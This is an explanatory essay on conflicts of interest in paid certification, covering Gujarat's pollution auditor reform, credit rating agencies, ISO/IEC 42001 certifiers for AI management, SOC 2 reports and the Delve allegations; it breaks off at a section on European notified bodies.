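Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, fine particles that harm the lungs. The colleges found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously similar, with most falling between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, low enough to pass without looking unusual.

| | Old system | New system |
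|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though auditors still reported too many readings just below the particulate limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so honest firms volunteering for the new system can't fully explain the improvement.

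About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which became less dirty but did not necessarily reach the legal limits. This makes sense because the board's punishments made an honest auditor a serious problem only for very dirty plants. Threats of closure and orders to cut off utilities made up less than 10 per cent of its responses to readings below 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70 per cent of its responses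 to readings above ten times the limit.

The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimated effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine, since the same plants had histories of violations. In each year, between a quarter and just over a third of the plants in each group submitted no audit at all, and better incentives for auditors do not stop a plant from avoiding an audit.

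Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, although they left out some of the plants' cleanup costs. They also tested more frequent official inspections. According to a grant report on Grantome, these were an expensive way to reduce pollution, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

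### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced the first three parts of the reform together, and the study was too small to test each one separately. Nobody therefore knows how much of the improvement came from central payment.

The parts probably depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if a fund paid them. If the fund paid less than the cost of an audit, auditors would still have to skip measurements. And if nobody checked the readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

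When auditors are assigned, they no longer risk losing fees by reporting honestly, but a bribe can replace those fees in the earlier formula. A false report is then profitable if the bribe exceeds p × L, the expected penalty. Suppose an auditor would lose 500,000 rupees of future work if the board caught it. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the plant would have to offer more than 100,000 rupees, over twice the audit fee. With a 2 per cent chance, any bribe above 10,000 rupees would be enough.

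Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system had been falling, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the bonuses started, reported levels jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to those under the old system. This suggests that auditors had still been understating pollution in the first year, despite the assigned clients, flat fees and repeat measurements.

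But the bonuses started for every auditor in the new system at once, so this comparison is weaker than the main experiment. The researchers also showed auditors how accurate their first-year readings had been, and some may have become more careful because they realised how closely they were being watched, regardless of the bonus. A government that copied only the central fund would be relying on the part of the reform with the least separate evidence.

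### When borrowers pay for their credit ratings

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, given on a scale whose top grade is usually AAA. Investors rely on ratings when they buy bonds, but the issuer (the company or government that sells the bonds) usually pays for the rating.

Investors used to pay for credit ratings through subscriptions. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. A common explanation for the change is that photocopiers made it easy to share ratings without paying. During the four years in between, the two largest agencies rated many of the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

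*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the agencies' ratings of the same bonds during this period. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After issuers began paying S&P, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to be generous, because it could expect a larger fee or because the bond was riskier.

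Comparing S&P with Moody's removes the effect of anything that changed both agencies' ratings, such as a recession. But S&P's higher ratings weren't necessarily less accurate, because S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, or companies may have given it better information once they became its customers. Better information doesn't as easily explain why ratings rose where the expected fee was larger. The evidence comes from ordinary corporate bonds in the 1970s, so it can't show how large the bias is today.

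Duflo and colleagues cite more recent research with similar findings. In a study by Strobl and Xia, an agency paid by issuers gave higher ratings than one paid by investors, and the gap was wider when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of other debts. The staff who rated these securities were closer to the business side and judged them less accurately than the staff who monitored them.

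The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends payment by issuers, arguing that it gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities roughly correctly, but they could still have rated all of them too highly. If 10 per cent of the top-rated securities and 40 per cent of the lowest-rated ones default, the order is correct, but anyone who thought the top rating meant almost no risk has been badly misled.

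Payment by investors creates a different bias. Making the users of a certificate pay for it helps only if they want it to be accurate, and some investors may not. Regulations often require insurers and banks to hold bonds with good ratings, or to set aside more capital for bonds with poor ones, so they may welcome a generous rating on a bond that pays high interest. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields.

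### Rating agencies that also sell advice

In 2010 India began requiring rating agencies to disclose what issuers paid them for other services. Those services include advice on managing risk and "rating assessments", in which an agency tells a company how a merger or other plan would affect its rating. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) uses the disclosures to compare different agencies' ratings of the same issuer in the same year. This comparison is hard to make in studies of auditors' advisory work, because a company usually has only one auditor.

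Agencies that sold other services to an issuer rated it 0.3 notches higher on average than agencies that did not. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A+, so this average is equivalent to an extra notch for three clients in ten. The difference grew with the amount the issuer paid and was especially large near ratings such as BBB-, where one notch can determine who may buy a bond.

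Companies that bought other services from the agency that rated them defaulted more often within a year than other companies with the same rating, and the more they paid, the larger the difference. If the agency had given these clients higher ratings because advising them helped it know them better, they should have defaulted no more often than the others. Companies in trouble may be more likely to seek advice on their debts, but an accurate rating should already take that trouble into account.

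Some of the 0.3 notches may still reflect companies' choice of agency, since a company might buy advice from whichever one already thinks most highly of it. But the disclosure rule may have discouraged the worst behaviour before Baghai and Becker could measure it. They also mention a small American study that found no significant link between what issuers paid the agencies and the issuers' ratings.

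The Indian agencies sold advice through separate subsidiaries with firewalls, much like the Joint Commission's arrangement with its consulting affiliate. The largest of them belong to S&P, Moody's and Fitch, so inexperience is unlikely to explain why the firewalls did not remove the effect. Fitch began selling rating assessments in 2002. The year before, its chief executive had said that the firm had considered selling them and seen the potential conflicts, because an agency that has promised a company a top rating finds it hard to change its mind.

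### Garages that test cars

Some American states let private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits. Drivers usually want their cars to pass. In *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002), Thomas Hubbard found that California drivers were 30 per cent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

Some garages seem to respond by manipulating results. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that the number of cars dropped abruptly just past the legal limit, which suggests that inspectors were helping borderline cars pass. When the state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars that this should have put at risk of failing passed immediately.

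Pierce and Toffel (2013), in *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring*, argue that whether selling other things makes a garage more lenient depends on what it sells and how its owner runs it. A garage with loyal customers has a reason to be lenient because it has more to lose by annoying a driver, but a business that would suffer more from a government penalty or a damaged reputation has a reason to be strict. A company with standard procedures can also monitor its own inspectors. Their analysis of millions of emissions tests supported these hypotheses.

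Other services can therefore add to the penalty for dishonesty (L) as well as the income at risk (A), which would be a reason not to treat every side business as equally dangerous. But drivers choose their garages, and those with dirty cars may look for lenient ones, so it is hard to separate the effect of the side business from the effect of its customers. A repair shop can also profit from failing a car, whereas a rating agency has no obvious way to profit from a bad rating.

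### The 2010 plan to assign credit raters

Before the financial crisis, a bank that disliked one credit rating agency's opinion of a new security could try another. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the main agencies to agree to charge upfront. This made an agency's pay depend less on whether the bank liked its rating, but the bank could still choose the agency.

In 2010 Senators Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, proposed ending issuers' choice of rating agency for structured securities, which are built from pools of mortgages or other loans. A board under the SEC would assign an agency to give each new security its first rating. Investors' representatives would hold most of the board's seats. The board could use a lottery, rotation or some other method, but it could not consider which agency the issuer preferred. It would also evaluate the agencies'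 performance every year.

The plan would have assigned an agency to the issuer, but the issuer would still have paid that agency's fee directly rather than through a common fund. The issuer could also have bought more ratings from agencies it chose. The Senate approved the plan in May 2010 by 64 votes to 35.

The large rating agencies opposed the proposed board, and the House of Representatives had left it out of its bill. When negotiators combined the two bills, they replaced the board with an order for the SEC to study the idea, and then to set up the board or a better system if it judged that this would serve the public interest. SEC staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place in May 2013. The SEC did not create the board, but in 2014 it adopted milder rules, including one that keeps agencies' sales staff out of rating decisions.

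### Would assigned certifiers do worse work?

Critics of the board said that agencies would have little reason to excel if a lottery assigned them work regardless of quality. This is a reasonable concern, but issuers don't necessarily reward quality either. Gujarat's auditors competed hard under the old system, mainly by offering cheap reports with the results plants wanted.

An assigning body could reward quality by giving more work to certifiers with better records, or by paying for accuracy as the Gujarat researchers did. Accuracy is much easier to judge in pollution audits than in credit ratings, because a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later. It may take several years to learn whether a bond's high rating was too generous, and a recession can make even a careful agency's work look poor. Agencies might also copy one another to avoid being the only one that is wrong.

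The assigning body might also make mistakes, such as giving a complicated security to an agency that doesn't understand it. It could reduce this risk by letting agencies qualify for particular kinds of security. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning certifiers for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business. Another check would be to let issuers buy a second opinion. They would probably look for a generous one, but investors could compare it with the assigned rating.

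Pooled fees are also hard to set. England has a close equivalent of fee pooling for local council audits. Public Sector Audit Appointments, a non-profit company, appoints auditors for nearly all councils, sets and collects the fees, and pays the audit firms. Auditors finished only 1 per cent of local audits for 2022–23 by the official deadline. Low fees were one cause, along with a shortage of auditors and stricter demands from their regulator. The company raised total fees for the following year by about 150 per cent. One bad decision about fees affects everybody in a pooled system, whereas when clients buy their own audits, a firm that can't cover its costs can ask for more money or leave.

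The danger of government influence is harder to dismiss. The SEC would have appointed the board's first members, and rating agencies rate government debt. In August 2011 S&P lowered its rating of the United States for the first time. In 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P over its ratings of mortgage securities, and S&P claimed that the lawsuit was revenge for the downgrade. S&P withdrew the claim when it settled the case for $1.375 billion in 2015. But if the government had also controlled which agencies received work, even an honest decision to give S&P less would have looked suspicious.

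A lottery leaves officials little opportunity to punish anyone, but a pure lottery also gives certifiers no reward for good work. A board that can reward quality can use the same discretion to reward obedience. A published formula based on past accuracy would be a sensible compromise where accuracy is easy to measure. Such a formula would be much harder to write for credit ratings, or for the evaluation of advanced AI, where some people have also proposed pooling fees.

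### Assigned auditors since the experiment

Gujarat adopted much of the reform. According to 3ie, a funder of the study, the pollution board approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015 that cited the results. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the new guidelines require random assignment. 3ie (2019) adds that auditors receive a predetermined fee, and according to the grant report on Grantome, the state also began paying for audits centrally. These sources do not show that the permanent scheme works as well as the experiment did. Duflo and colleagues warned that the people who repeat the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

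In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules, which create a national system of registered environmental auditors to supplement official inspections. The rules require auditors to be assigned to projects at random and listed in a public online register. They also forbid auditors to examine their own earlier work or accept gifts from the companies they audit.

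But the rules leave later guidelines to set audit fees and how they are paid, so they do not themselves stop a company from paying its auditor directly. They are also unclear about who chooses the auditor. One rule requires random assignment, but another says an auditor's duties include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", the company behind the project. If companies can still assign some audits, auditors will still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

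Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs central or pooled fees, rotation, and repeat audits focused on the riskiest projects. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* focuses more on unclear authority and a lack of transparency. The ministry selects the agency that certifies and registers auditors, can revoke that agency's role early for poor performance, and can bar individual auditors. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report prevails. That could correct a lenient audit, but it could also override an honest one when the government wants a project to go ahead.

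## Standards bodies and certificates for AI management

Companies mostly buy certificates for AI management because customers ask for them, whereas Gujarat's factories bought audits because a court ordered them to. Private organisations write the standard, certify companies against it and accredit the certifiers, and most of them depend on fees from the organisations they serve or examine. ISO's rules are meant to control the resulting conflicts of interest, mainly by forbidding certifiers to sell certain advice. Such bans may not solve a problem raised in 2026 by the affair of Delve, a company that sells compliance software, which is that a software vendor can come between a client and its auditor.

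### How standards bodies earn their money

ISO gets most of its income from its national members' subscriptions and from sales of standards. Experts from companies, governments and universities write the standards without pay from ISO. A copy of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, costs about 200 Swiss francs. A job applicant who wants to know what Workday had to do for its certificate must buy the document or trust somebody's summary.

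A standards body that depends on selling its standards earns more when more companies adopt them, so it has some reason to write standards that companies can meet. It also has a reason to oppose free copies, but courts have made free copies harder to block when the law relies on private standards. In 2023 a US appeals court allowed a nonprofit to post such standards online for free. In 2024 the European Union's highest court ruled that the European Commission had to disclose several standards on toy safety. If sales of standards fall, these bodies have more reason to sell certification.

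UL, the American testing organisation whose mark appears on many electrical goods, began in Chicago in 1894, when fire insurers paid an engineer to test electrical equipment. Insurers lose money when a faulty lamp burns down a building, so they wanted honest results. Manufacturers later paid for most of the testing.

Since 2022 UL has consisted of three organisations. UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit, studies hazards such as battery fires. UL Standards & Engagement, also a nonprofit, writes standards. UL Solutions, a company, tests and certifies products and also sells software and advice. In April 2024 UL Solutions listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange. UL Standards & Engagement sold the shares, raising about $950 million, and kept control of the company.

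The people who write UL's standards therefore no longer work for the business that tests products against them. But the standards organisation still owns shares in that business, UL Solutions, and a standard that required more tests could raise their value. Rivals such as Intertek also test products against UL's standards, so UL Solutions would collect only part of the extra fees.

The British Standards Institution (BSI) is the UK's national standards body, and the same group sells certification and training around the world. It is also a notified body, which means it assesses products under European law. BSI earns far more from certification than from selling standards. The international standards for quality management and information security both grew out of British standards that BSI published, and BSI now sells certificates for both. It also sells courses on how to implement ISO/IEC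 42001, and certificates to companies that have implemented it.

BSI has a royal charter and no shareholders, so nobody presses it for dividends. Its managers still need income to pay staff and expand, which is presumably why its certification business grew so large. BSI tells customers that it will not certify a management system if any part of the group has provided consultancy on it.

### ISO's impartiality rules

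ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules that BSI and other certifiers of management systems must follow to be accredited. NABCB, which accredits certifiers in India, has turned these rules into a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, with the extra requirements for AI added in red.

| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| The certifier, or a company it controls, sells consultancy on management systems | Forbidden, even if the buyer is not a client |
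| The certifier carries out internal audits for a client it certifies | Forbidden |
| The certifier carried out internal audits before the company became a client | Wait two years before certifying |
| A related company advised the client | A significant threat; waiting two years is a recognised remedy |
| A member of staff advised the client | Keep that person off the client's audit; two years is again a recognised period |
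| A consultancy offers to carry out audits for the certifier | Forbidden, although the certifier may hire individual auditors |

The first rule is stricter than Sarbanes-Oxley, which restricts only what accounting firms sell to the companies they audit.

But the ban covers only the certifier's own legal entity and the companies it controls. A parent company can own both a certifier and a consultancy, because neither controls the other. If the consultancy finishes helping a vendor of hiring software on 1 March 2026, the certifier can take the vendor as a client from 1 March 2028. The rulebook calls this two-year wait "a recognized mitigation", which leaves some room for a certifier to persuade its accreditor to accept another safeguard.

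Certifiers also may not link themselves to consultancies in their marketing. A certifier may not suggest that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper with a particular consultancy. If a consultancy makes the same claim about the certifier, the certifier must act to correct it.

The certifier must first oversee its own impartiality by listing the threats from its owners, staff, finances and contracts, including commissions for referring clients, and documenting how it reduces each one. It must also consult interested parties without letting any single interest dominate, for example through a committee that could include clients, trade associations, regulators and consumer groups. Its top managers then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They also supervise its finances, so they are judging a risk from which their own business benefits.

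The rules require a certifier to show that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, but they do not limit the client's fee or set a threshold for income from one client, like the EU's 15 per cent for auditors. They also never require a client to change its certifier. In the formula from the first section, the ban on consultancy brings A close to zero. However, a certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two, so the certifier still expects a fee every year. Its honesty therefore depends heavily on the chance that somebody catches a false pass.

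### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for AI

ISO/IEC 42006 appeared in July 2025. It applies these rules to certifiers of AI management systems and widens the ban on advice. In the standard's sample text, ISO (2025) forbids a certifier to give its 42001 clients consultancy on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It specifically mentions serving as a client's external data protection officer. A certifier may not:

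- give a client company-specific advice as a consultancy service
- recommend specific solutions for the client's AI systems, its management system, or its AI-related processes, services and products
- carry out a preliminary exercise that amounts to an audit, produces forbidden advice or serves as a reason to shorten the real audit
- run the client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment"

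Certifiers may still teach courses that are open to the public, provided they use only generic, publicly available information. This does not cover training inside a client's company. Certifiers may also visit a client before the audit, but only to settle its scope and find out whether the client is ready.

The hiring vendor's certifier can therefore check whether the vendor has any procedure for testing age bias, report that it has none and postpone the audit, but it can't run a rehearsal, list the weak answers and suggest better ones. ISO's rule is much stricter than the coming federal limits on American hospital accreditors, who will still be able to sell mock inspections most of the time.

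The rule against certifiers advising their clients is harder to apply to technical testing. A certifier might want to sell the vendor a security test of the same AI system that its management certificate covers. If the testers only report what broke, they have arguably given no advice. But clients usually pay for such tests to learn how to fix the problems, and a list of specific fixes would be advice.

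ISO/IEC 42006 also sets binding rules on audit length. A minimum number of audit days makes it harder for certifiers to undercut one another as Gujarat's auditors did. Everyone on an audit team needs some knowledge of AI, and the team as a whole must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

Certifiers must also carry insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. It covers damage from organisational failures to meet ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO notes that it is not product liability cover. Insurance makes it more likely that an injured party can collect, but the insurer then bears part of L, the certifier's loss when a false pass comes to light. Higher premiums after a claim would restore some of the deterrent.

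### What a 42001 certificate covers

To earn a 42001 certificate, a company has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, consider how its systems could affect people, and audit itself. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company may leave some out if it can justify doing so.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a pass mark for AI systems. Suppose the hiring vendor tests its software every quarter, records that applicants over 50 rank slightly lower, discusses the gap at a management meeting and decides it is acceptable. An auditor might disagree with that decision but still find that the process meets the standard. The certificate would be accurate, but an older applicant would be wrong to take it as proof of fair treatment.

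The same is true of the most capable models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced an ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025. A certifier had examined how the company manages AI, which is different from testing whether Claude could help someone build a weapon.

The certificate is still useful because a company that keeps records of its tests and has named somebody to act on them is more likely to notice a dangerous fault, and investigators can find out later what it knew. ISO also allows a product certification scheme to draw on a 42001 certificate to avoid repeating tests. But a mark on the AI product itself would need such a scheme, with its own product requirements.

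Buyers should also read the certificate's scope. A company chooses which activities and offices its management system covers, so a certificate may cover the team that builds a customer-service chatbot but not the team that ranks job applicants.

### Who accredits the certifiers, and who pays

National accreditors include UKAS in Britain, COFRAC in France, ANAB in the United States and NABCB in India. NABCB, for example, gives certifiers a checklist on which they write down where their procedures deal with each requirement, and its assessors mark each entry yes or no and add comments. Accreditors also visit certifiers' offices and watch their auditors work with real clients, which is a better test because a certifier can sell forbidden advice despite having a good written policy against it.

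Certifiers pay for their accreditation, usually through an application fee, a charge for assessors' time and an annual fee. Accreditors therefore have the same conflict of interest as certifiers, since the organizations they assess pay them. An accreditor that suspends a large certifier may lose a good part of its income.

European law reduces the risk by limiting competition. A 2008 regulation gives each EU member state a single national accreditor, which may not seek a profit or compete with certifiers or other national accreditors. A certifier must normally use the one in its own country, so it can't easily punish a strict accreditor by leaving. In the United States, several accreditors cover management systems, so a dissatisfied certifier can switch. The best known, ANAB, belongs to the American National Standards Institute, which also coordinates and sells standards.

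Accreditors evaluate one another under international agreements, so that a certificate from one country counts in others. They have the expertise to do this, but each may be lenient because the others will evaluate it in turn. Accreditors also have no levy like the one that funds the PCAOB, so they have little money for work that certifiers would prefer not to pay for, such as repeating a sample of the certifiers' audits without warning.

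Public registers can expose forged certificates, but not genuine ones issued by lenient certifiers. In CertSearch, the international database of accredited certificates, an employer can check whether a company's certificate is valid, what it covers, and who issued it. Certifiers must also confirm a certificate's status and scope to anyone who asks. But the public cannot see the audit report, the faults the auditors found, the fee, or any other services the client bought. Companies that applied and failed do not appear either, so nobody can work out how often a certifier refuses applicants.

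### SOC 2 reports

American software companies more often show customers a SOC 2 report. This is an accountant's opinion on the company's controls for protecting customer data, under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). It covers security and, if the client wishes, areas such as privacy and availability. People often call it a certification, but it is not one, according to a podcast from the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine.

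| | SOC 2 report | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | A licensed accounting firm | A certifier, accredited or not |
| Subject | Controls over customers' data | Management of AI |
| Result | A detailed report with an opinion | A certificate; the audit report stays private |
| Who may see it | Selected customers and partners | Anyone |
| Who checks the issuer | Other accountants (peer review) and state boards | An accreditor, if the certifier has one |
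| Who pays the issuer | Usually the client | The client |

State law protects the accountants' role. The Delaware Code, for example, counts examinations under the AICPA's attestation standards, such as SOC 2, as regulated accounting work. A software company can therefore collect a client's evidence, but it can't sign the opinion.

The PCAOB does not inspect SOC 2 work, because its inspections cover audits of public companies and brokers. The main routine check is peer review, in which one accounting firm examines a sample of another's work, normally every three years. The firm under review chooses its reviewer and pays for the review. In its guidance on the programme, the AICPA (2026) suggests questions to ask when choosing a reviewer.

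Dozens of software vendors now sell tools that help companies prepare for SOC 2. A good tool can pull evidence straight from the client's systems, replacing the folders of screenshots and spreadsheets that auditors used to receive. But Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) describes vendors that promise results within weeks or even hours, then pass clients to networks of small accounting firms. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, complained that some of these firms' reports are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". Schellman competes with those firms, so he had a commercial reason to criticize them, but the article appeared in February, before the accusations against Delve became public.

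An auditor that refuses to certify a client risks losing that client's fee. If a vendor referred the client, the auditor also risks losing the vendor's other referrals. As an invented example, suppose a small firm gets 200 clients a year from one vendor and earns $2,500 from each. If a refusal carries a 5 per cent chance that the vendor will send its customers elsewhere, the expected loss is $25,000 a year (0.05 × 200 × $2,500), on top of the $2,500 fee the firm may lose from the client it refused. No single client provides much of the firm's income, so a rule about dependence on large clients would not address this risk.

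### The allegations against Delve

Delve, founded in 2023, sold software that it said could use AI to make companies compliant in days. It went through Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and raised $32 million in July 2025. In March 2026 an anonymous author, deepdelver (2026), accused the company in *Delve* of helping hundreds of customers fake compliance. The author claimed to work for one of those customers and to have investigated with people from several others after clients were told by email that their audit reports had leaked.

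According to deepdelver, the process worked like this:

1. Delve gave the client ready-made policies, risk assessments and even minutes of board meetings that had never taken place.
2. The client clicked to accept them.
3. Delve wrote the auditor's tests and conclusions before any auditor had looked at the evidence.
4. An accounting firm from Delve's network signed the report.

If the third step happened, the signature was almost worthless, because the auditor had not formed its own opinion. Delve would also have been judging material it had supplied, an extreme form of self-review. deepdelver alleges that almost all of Delve's recent clients went through one of two audit firms, and that Delve told customers it had never failed an audit.

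According to the author, Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then $13,000, and then $6,000 after the customer mentioned a competitor. The final price also included an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for information security and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. If the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned $30 an hour, with nothing left for the auditors.

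deepdelver published links to the leaked spreadsheet and reports, so other people could compare the reports for themselves. Identical wording is fairly easy to confirm. It is much harder to show from a finished report that the auditor did no work, since honest firms use templates too. The author is also not a neutral witness. By the article's own account, the author's company adopted policies that it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them.

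The customer wanted a report to show its own customers, and it went ahead despite its doubts about the process. Someone who pays for a certificate only to show it to others has little reason to complain that it was too easy to get.

### Delve's denial

Delve's founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, denied the accusations. The Tech (2026) reports that in a video on 3 April they blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik wrote that someone had apparently bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign. He called the posts a mixture of fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. He argued that every compliance platform supplies policy templates, and that Delve also ran more than 600 automated tests.

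Stolen documents can be genuine, so how the evidence came out does not settle whether it is true. In the statement, Kaushik rebuts specific claims about Delve's AI, automated tests, policy templates and use of open-source code, but does not directly answer the most serious charge, that Delve drafted auditors' conclusions.

Kaushik also apologised and wrote that Delve had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standards. The company was removing some audit firms from its network, offering customers free repeat audits and putting them in direct contact with their auditors. It had also halted "any automation that interacts with audit workflows", and it promised to make clear that its templates for policies, board meetings and risk assessments were only starting points. These changes match several of deepdelver's complaints rather closely. They are not an admission of fraud, because a company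 that had done nothing wrong might make them to calm its customers.

Customers and investors acted before any ruling. Y Combinator removed Delve, which Kocalar described as "parting ways", and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that clients including the AI companies Lovable and Wispr Flow announced they were moving to rival platforms. This shows that a compliance company can quickly lose customers and backers when its reputation is damaged. But it happened only after a leak, and the companies that had relied on the reports had apparently not objected to them before.

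### Lawsuits and the accountants' response

The affair has reached the courts through a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* describes a proposed class action by workers and job applicants, which accuses Mercor and two of its vendors, Delve and LiteLLM, of negligently failing to protect personal information. The plaintiffs still have to prove negligence, and even a judgment against Delve would not establish that it had written auditors' conclusions.

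The AICPA responded with guidance for the whole profession that does not mention Delve. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), SOC 2 work does not meet professional standards if the firm fails to adapt it to the client and produces identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Peer reviewers received an alert in May that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. That makes sense, because a copied report can look good until someone compares it with another.

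If a firm's deadlines look unrealistic or there are other warning signs, reviewers may compare several files, often about five, from different partners. A firm that fails may have to pay an outsider to review its work. From 1 June, the AICPA also planned to contact reviewers of firms with SOC 2 practices early in each review. Its experts already check some peer reviewers' conclusions, which partly makes up for firms choosing their own reviewers.

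These are sensible improvements, but five files is a small sample for a firm that signs hundreds of reports a year, and accountants are still checking other accountants. Only a state board can take away an accountant's licence. Jeff Cook, an accountant who advises the AICPA on SOC 2, said that firms that do not follow the standards should be reported to their state board, but someone has to notice the violation first.

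The AICPA is also considering a "SOC Quality Center", which would give participating firms a badge. Customers might find a badge easier to use than peer review results, but the AICPA would be issuing another certificate that its own members want.

Companies that receive SOC 2 reports could do more of the checking. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recommends asking which systems the report covers, how old the tests are, who carried them out and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest. It also suggests being suspicious if dozens or hundreds of organisations all report no incidents. A large bank has the resources to read reports this closely, but a small company with 50 suppliers will probably file them without doing so.

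### Selling the software and the audit together

Some companies openly sell both compliance software and audits. Thoropass sells the software and offers audits through an affiliated accounting firm. A-LIGN began as an audit firm and built its own software for collecting evidence, and it also certifies management systems. Both say they follow the AICPA's rules on independence, and A-LIGN must also follow ISO's to keep its accreditation. Vanta and Drata, two of the largest software vendors, leave the audit to outside firms and introduce customers to them.

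A company that both sells the software and audits its customers knows its own product, so its auditors may need less time and can spot tampered evidence. It also can't blame a distant partner for a bad report. But it earns money from the software only while the customer stays, and a customer that fails its audit may cancel both services. An outside auditor that gets most of its work from one vendor is under similar pressure, though its clients may not know it.

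The AICPA mostly asks accountants to judge these arrangements case by case. They must identify threats to their independence and adopt safeguards, and if the safeguards are not enough they must decline the work. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) gives examples of contract terms that can cause trouble:

- the vendor sells a package that includes the audit and sets the audit fee
- the vendor fixes a deadline whatever the auditor thinks the work requires
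- the vendor may observe the audit or sit in on discussions with the client
- the auditor has to pay the vendor to see the evidence
- the auditor and the vendor promise not to disparage each other

The auditor must set its own fee, and the price may reflect time saved because the auditor knows the tool. If the vendor belongs to the auditor's network, the auditor must consider the vendor's interests when judging its own independence. Auditors are responsible for what vendors promise on their behalf, and advertising a "100% pass rate" may break the rules. Referral payments may have to be disclosed to the client in writing.

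ISO's approach is stricter, but its effect depends on whether compliance software counts as consultancy. A program that only stores evidence probably doesn't. A program that writes a company's AI policy, fills in its risk assessment and tells it which controls to adopt does much of a consultant's work, even if every customer gets the same text. If accreditors treated such software as consultancy, a certifier could not sell it or own a company that did, and would normally have to wait two years before certifying a sister company's customers.

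Accreditors could enforce the marketing rule without settling that question for every product. They can use a search engine to find consultancies that promise faster or cheaper certification through a particular certifier, so they would not need a whistleblower or a leaked spreadsheet.

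## European notified bodies: from breast implants to the AI Act

No law requires a company to have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before it sells AI, but a company needs a certificate from a notified body to sell breast implants in the European Union. A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that an EU country has designated to assess products before they go on sale. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also relies on notified bodies to assess some AI systems.

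### One certificate for the whole EU market

An authority in each member state checks whether an organisation is competent and independent enough to assess a type of product. If it is, the authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which is why the organisation is called a notified body. *Notification*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that only bodies that have passed this procedure may carry out assessments under the AI Act.

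The manufacturer chooses a notified body in any member state and pays it. With the body's certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on its product and sell it in every EU country. Makers of simple products, such as ordinary bandages, do their own assessments.

This system lets manufacturers look for a lenient certifier, as Gujarat's factories did, and choose among countries. In 2012 reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of a fictitious hip implant with dangerous design faults. They found a notified body prepared to certify it.

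### The PIP breast implants

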